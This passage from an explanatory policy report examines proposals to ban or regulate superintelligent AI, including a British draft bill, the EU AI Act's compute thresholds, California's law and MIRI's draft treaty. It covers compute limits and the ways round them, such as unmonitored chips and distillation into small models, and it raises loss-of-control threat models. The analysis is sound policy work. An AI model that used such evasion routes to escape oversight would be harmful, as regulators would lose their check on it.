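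The official precautions would also apply before any harm occurred. Developers would have to filter their training data for material that builds precursor skills, avoid rewarding those skills in training, and watch for other abilities that improve them indirectly. O'Brien and colleagues' experiments suggest that filtering could work for knowledge of biological weapons. It would be harder for manipulation and acquiring money, because a model can learn those skills from novels, business advice and ordinary conversation. The requirement about indirect improvement is sensible in principle, but following it might mean withholding programming ability, which improves hacking but is also something most customers want.

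### Specialised AI

Pinsent Masons reports that Sobel told the Commons AI promises "vast benefits for science, medicine and the UK’s prosperity", but that superintelligent AI is different. ControlAI makes the same contrast in its campaign and says a ban would not affect specialised applications.

The draft has no exemption for specialised systems, so even the narrow cyber weapon would be illegal. It is also no defence that the work was meant to produce benefits or was a by-product of other research. Most specialised AI would remain legal because, like a program for spotting tumours, it can't threaten the army. AlphaFold, which Leahy and Alfour mention among precursors with scientific value, is a slightly harder case because better predictions of protein shapes could conceivably help someone design a toxin. But a scientist decides what AlphaFold works on, so it doesn't have the skill "independently"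 and the draft probably wouldn't restrict it.

The claim is therefore mostly right about specialised AI. The products at risk are the general ones, especially agents that write code, spend money or do research with little supervision, and those are what the largest AI companies are trying to sell.

### The government's answer

More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Burnham on 11 September asking him to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. Sobel says over 125 parliamentarians support ControlAI's more general call for binding regulation.

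According to Stan, the government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government was still exploring narrower measures against national security risks. In an answer to a parliamentary question, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the minister Kanishka Narayan said there was considerable uncertainty about AGI and superintelligence, but that the possibility of their development "must be taken seriously".

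A backbencher's bill very rarely becomes law without government support. The Commons scheduled the second reading, the first full debate on a bill's principles, for Friday 13 November, but that debate almost certainly didn't take place. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, describes a debate six days later, led by a Plaid Cymru MP, as the first in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI. Bills introduced under the Ten Minute Rule usually come far down the list on Fridays, and if time runs out, a single MP can block one by calling "object".

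On 30 November, Burnham moved closer to the bill's supporters, though not to the bill itself. He told a parliamentary committee that AI systems able to build themselves without human control would be a "dangerous tipping point", according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The AI Security Institute had written to him that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. He proposed an international "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails: human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit. The draft bill calls the development he warned about an accelerant and would punish it with life imprisonment. Under his guardrails, developers would report it and let experts examine it, which requires a definition of automated AI research but not of superintelligence.

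## Laws and a draft treaty that use generality and training compute

Laws already in force regulate advanced AI without defining superintelligence. The European Union's AI Act covers models that can do many different tasks, and adds duties for those trained with a very large amount of computation. California's law on the largest models also uses training computation to determine which models it covers. A draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, would go much further and ban large training runs worldwide (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*).

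### What the EU counts as general-purpose

The AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model". *Article 51* on artificialintelligenceact.eu describes this as a model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into many other products. The definition doesn't compare the model with people, so a model could be worse than an average adult at everything it does and still qualify. The threshold is therefore far below AGI. The definition covers the models behind most chatbots and coding assistants, but not Stockfish or AlphaFold.

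The words "significant", "competently" and "wide" need interpreting, and the European Commission, which enforces these rules, published guidance in July 2025. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations (FLOP) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reports that an earlier working paper had set the threshold at $10^{22}$.

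Training compute is only evidence that a model meets the Act's definition of general-purpose. A speech transcriber trained with more than $10^{23}$ FLOP could still be too narrow to qualify, while a model trained with less could qualify if it were general enough. The guidance also isn't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The definition also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. This could be a serious gap, because a company might keep its strongest model in-house to do AI research. But the Commission treats a model as on the market if the company uses it internally for processes essential to a product or service it provides to others. A company could still dispute whether research on a future model is essential to a current product.

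### Systemic risk at $10^{25}$ FLOP

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model carries what the Act calls systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Commission explains as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than $10^{25}$ FLOP in total.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that a model will reach it. The developer can argue that the model isn't as capable as its compute suggests, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Developers of designated or presumed models must test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect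 the models from theft. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that don't comply.

This procedure allows for the weaknesses of compute as a measure. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold is harmless, and the Commission can add a dangerous model that falls below it. Both corrections take time and depend on somebody noticing the error, but neither requires a definition of superintelligence.

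### Counting the operations

A developer can estimate training compute before training begins. The usual approximation for a language model is

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where $C$ is compute in FLOP, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. For each token, the computer multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. In a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, $N$ includes only those.

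A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore takes

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 6.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

The table shows the thresholds in five sets of rules. The California figure comes from the description of the law in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026).

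| More than | Rule | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{22}$ FLOP | Draft treaty | Training needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| $10^{23}$ FLOP | EU guidance | A model that generates language, images or video probably counts as general-purpose |
| $10^{23}$ FLOP | Draft treaty | Ban on further training of an existing model |
| $10^{24}$ FLOP | Draft treaty | Ban on training a new model |
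| $10^{25}$ FLOP | EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk |
| $10^{25}$ FLOP | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US bill) | Pause on development |
| $10^{26}$ FLOP | California's Senate Bill 53 | The model is a "frontier model", with duties concerning catastrophic risks and safety incidents |

The EU would classify the 70-billion-parameter model as general-purpose but wouldn't presume that it poses systemic risk. California's frontier rules and the American pause wouldn't apply to it. The draft treaty would prohibit it, because its training compute is more than six times the limit for new models.

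The EU and the American bill both use a threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP, but a developer that exceeds it in Europe has to test and report, whereas one that exceeded it during the American pause would have to stop work. If the threshold covered a harmless assistant by mistake, its developer would have to do some paperwork under the first rule but would lose the whole product under the second. A threshold therefore needs to be more accurate when it triggers a ban than when it triggers an inspection.

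### How efficiency changes a threshold

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If it falls by a factor of $g$, a hundredfold reduction takes

$$t = \frac{\ln 100}{\ln g} \text{ years}$$

If the training compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, matching a model that takes $10^{26}$ FLOP to train today will take $10^{24}$ FLOP after about 4.2 years. If it falls sixfold a year, the same drop will take about 2.6 years. A model as capable as one just over California's threshold could then be trained at the draft treaty's limit for new models.

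The rate is quite uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimated that the required compute halves about every eight months, with a 95 per cent range of 5 to 14 months. At those rates, a hundredfold reduction could take from under three years to nearly eight. Their data ended in 2023 and measured how well models predict text, and progress in planning or programming may differ. Cunningham and colleagues' 2026 estimate is similar, a roughly threefold reduction a year, but it doesn't settle how wide the range should be.

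Progress also comes in sudden jumps that an average rate doesn't show. Ho and colleagues estimated that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. A regulator who lowered a threshold on a fixed schedule could therefore fall nearly two years behind after a single invention.

Meanwhile, the compute that leading developers use for frontier models has been growing four- to fivefold a year, or tenfold in about a year and a half, according to a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI. A threshold that only the most advanced models exceed at first therefore soon covers many ordinary ones.

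These two trends give regulators opposite reasons to change the threshold. A threshold meant to supervise the most advanced models should rise as developers use more compute, while one meant to prevent a particular dangerous ability should fall as that ability takes less compute to produce. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its thresholds when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", and mentions better algorithms and hardware as reasons. Because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, this requirement suggests raising the threshold, whereas a ban on superintelligence would need to lower it.

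Reviewing the threshold was one of the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarises a report of an internal note. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at $10^{25}$.

Compute is measurable, like uranium enrichment, but it makes a less stable legal limit because the amount needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. The enrichment needed for a bomb depends on physics and stays the same.

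### Rules that don't define general-purpose AI

Few other governments have followed the EU's approach. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty "AI middle powers", which they define as jurisdictions that have influence over AI but host no frontier developer. These include the EU itself, Japan, Brazil, Kenya and the United Kingdom. Britain's inclusion is debatable because Google DeepMind is based there, although DeepMind's parent company is American.

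Researchers found 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and proposals with provisions relevant to general-purpose AI. Of these, 59 (58 per cent) didn't define it or any equivalent term. The other 42 contained 52 definitions, because some had more than one. Just over two thirds of the definitions didn't mention the ability to perform a variety of tasks. Many instead defined generative AI by listing what it produces, such as text, images and sound. A definition of that kind would cover a program that can only draw cartoon cats, and might exclude a system that could manage a company but produced only decisions.

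Fifteen of the twenty binding laws in the sample imposed obligations without defining the class of AI they applied to, whereas nearly half of the non-binding documents included a definition. Only the EU and South Korea used a capability threshold such as compute or let an official designate a model. Most other jurisdictions relied on whether a system fitted a written description. Prohibitions were nearly four times as likely to concern how somebody uses a system as what the system can do.

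Schwab and colleagues looked for six features in each definition, including scale, variety of tasks and high potential impact. Only the EU's definitions covered all six, partly because the researchers drew on the AI Act when they chose the features. The twenty jurisdictions are also not a representative sample. But the counts show that a government can regulate AI without a good definition of generality, mostly by regulating uses.

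Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that regulating uses is usually better than regulating models. One model can write children's stories, draft contracts and write code. The first use raises questions about suitable content, the second about confidentiality and invented facts, and the third about security flaws. A rule about the model has to ignore these differences and rely mostly on technical properties such as size and compute, which are easy to measure but only loosely related to the harms. Wang and colleagues conclude that such rules tend to be broad but shallow.

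Compute thresholds can also cover harmless systems and miss harmful ones. Wang and colleagues give the examples of a climate model that needs a great deal of computation and a misinformation bot that needs little. The climate model is a weaker objection to the AI Act than to a rule based on compute alone, because the Act also tests for generality, and a model that only simulates the climate isn't general-purpose. The combined test excludes many harmless systems that either test alone would cover, but it would still miss the bot, or a small, specialised program that attacks computer networks.

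A threshold also gives developers a reason to find methods that avoid it. Wang and colleagues compare this with the EU's rules on genetically modified crops, which applied to a particular way of editing DNA. Some seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, and got commercially useful new traits without falling under the rules. An AI developer could similarly train a small model to imitate a large one, and the small model's training compute would be a poor measure of its capability.

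Wang and colleagues still accept technical thresholds as a last resort, when rules about uses are impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the costs. Their examples of catastrophic harm include biological weapons and the loss of control over advanced AI. Their argument is therefore much stronger against using compute thresholds to regulate everyday products than against using them to prevent superintelligence, since nobody could wait to see how a superintelligence was used before deciding whether to allow it.

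Training compute works well for deciding which developers have to answer questions before training, because developers can calculate it and inspectors can check it, but it is a poor guide to which systems are dangerous. As with test scores, a threshold low enough to allow for several years of better algorithms would cover many everyday assistants, while a higher one could miss a dangerous system that took less compute to train.

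### The draft treaty's limits on training

The MIRI draft defines superintelligence as AI with superhuman cognitive ability great enough to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". A cyber weapon that people had to direct wouldn't meet this definition, although it could meet the British bill's. The MIRI definition is as hard to apply as the threat tests in the American and British bills, and two governments would be unlikely to agree about a borderline case.

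The treaty hardly relies on the definition, however, because it presumes that a developer who breaks the treaty's training limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict a new model's capabilities before training it. They chose to limit compute because the amount can be known in advance.

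Anyone could train a model with less than $10^{22}$ FLOP without permission. For training runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP, the developer would have to submit its code and data, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, either of whom could refuse. This would affect quite small projects. A hospital that trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens would use $1.2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, so it would need approval from both governments.

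The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training above $10^{24}$ FLOP, a threshold that between 50 and 100 models had exceeded by mid-2025. They set the limit below the leading models to leave a margin for better algorithms. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships and made its members scrap dozens they already had, and a 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The 1974 cap applied to the explosion itself, whereas a compute limit applies to what goes into a model, so compute is a less direct measure of the danger.

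To enforce the limits, the treaty would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 of NVIDIA's H100s to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At their full rated speed, they perform about $1.6 \times 10^{16}$ operations a second, so a run of $10^{22}$ FLOP takes around a week and one of $10^{24}$ takes about two years. Both would take longer in practice because chips run well below their rated speed. A developer secretly breaking the ban with unmonitored chips would need a long time or many separate sites.

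That protection would weaken as algorithms improved. If the compute needed to train a given model fell threefold a year, a model that now needs $10^{24}$ FLOP would need $10^{22}$ in just over four years, and 16 chips could train it in about a week. Eventually home computers could train it. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try. The treaty therefore has to restrict research as well.

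### Banning research on better algorithms

The draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on training models across scattered sites, making AI chips, and designing more efficient ones. A technical body under the treaty would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must ban. Members couldn't fund, teach or publish the banned work.

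Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, protecting whistleblowers and placing auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough to make this conceivable, but accept that a small group working on a completely different kind of AI with ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

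The draft encourages research on particular applications, including medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and specialised robots, as long as it doesn't advance "general cognitive capabilities". The technical body could also exempt self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other safe uses from the training limits, even above $10^{24}$ FLOP.

These exceptions bring back the problem of defining generality, which the compute limits had mostly avoided. The draft doesn't define general cognitive capabilities, and a method invented for one application can turn out to be useful for many. For example, "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the Transformer in 2017 mainly as a better way to translate between languages. Had the treaty been in force, an official would have had to judge from a translation paper whether the method would lead to much more capable general models. Stopping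 the project would have looked excessive at the time, even though the algorithm became central to AI over the following decade.

The technical body could change the research categories and the compute limits. In an emergency, its director could change them immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to approve. This is much faster than amending most treaties. It also means a researcher couldn't tell from the treaty alone whether next year's project would be legal.

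### What would happen to everyday assistants

The treaty would let companies keep running their existing models, so people could keep using the versions of ChatGPT that existed when the treaty took effect. Developers could also make limited changes to these models. With the inspectors' approval, they could use up to $10^{23}$ FLOP for further training, which is enough to train a 70-billion-parameter model on about 240 billion more tokens. That might be enough to teach the model about recent events or a new programming language. Replacing the model with a much larger one would be illegal.

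The treaty separates everyday AI from superintelligence mostly by date. It allows existing products but stops developers from building their successors, so regulators don't have to identify which abilities an assistant needs. Customers would lose later improvements, including many unrelated to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal gives up beneficial capabilities, but consider this worthwhile because they believe the alternative could kill everyone.

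EU law sets a much higher threshold for changes to existing models. A company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model becomes responsible for it as a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 70-billion-parameter model, that is $2.1 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, or 21 times the treaty's limit. If the company can't find out how much compute went into a model with systemic risk, Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that it can use a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP as the threshold instead. But a modest amount of further training can greatly improve a particular skill, such as writing proofs or finding security flaws, so even a change well below these thresholds could matter for safety.

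### Compute spent in use

None of these thresholds counts the computation a finished model uses to answer questions. Generating one token takes about two operations per parameter, because the model isn't updating its parameters. For the 70-billion-parameter model, a 1,000-token answer takes about $1.4 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP. If the model first reasons for a million tokens, the figure is about a thousand times higher. Its training compute and legal classification are the same in both cases, although the second answer may be much better.

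GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness more than tripled between low and maximum reasoning effort, with no further training. Companies can also run thousands of copies of a model at once. A training compute threshold therefore doesn't measure how much work a model will do or how well.

A law could limit the compute that companies use to run models, but this would directly affect everyday products. Ten million people asking for recipes might use about as much compute as a thousand agents doing AI research. To tell them apart, an inspector would have to look at what the models were doing, which would raise problems of privacy and scale.

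The draft treaty is designed to avoid such inspections. With the algorithms of 2025, training needed much faster connections between chips than running a finished model did, so inspectors could allow only slow connections and be fairly sure, without reading anyone's conversations, that nobody was training a large model. Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that existing models aren't doing dangerous work.

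They thought this was acceptable because, as of August 2025, existing models didn't obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. That assumption soon became outdated. A year later, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's AI research work under human supervision. Scher and colleagues warn that once AI can substantially automate its own development, governments will have to control its use as well as its training. If the models of 2026 are close to that point, a treaty that let companies keep running them would also need inspectors to check what the companies were using their coding assistants for.
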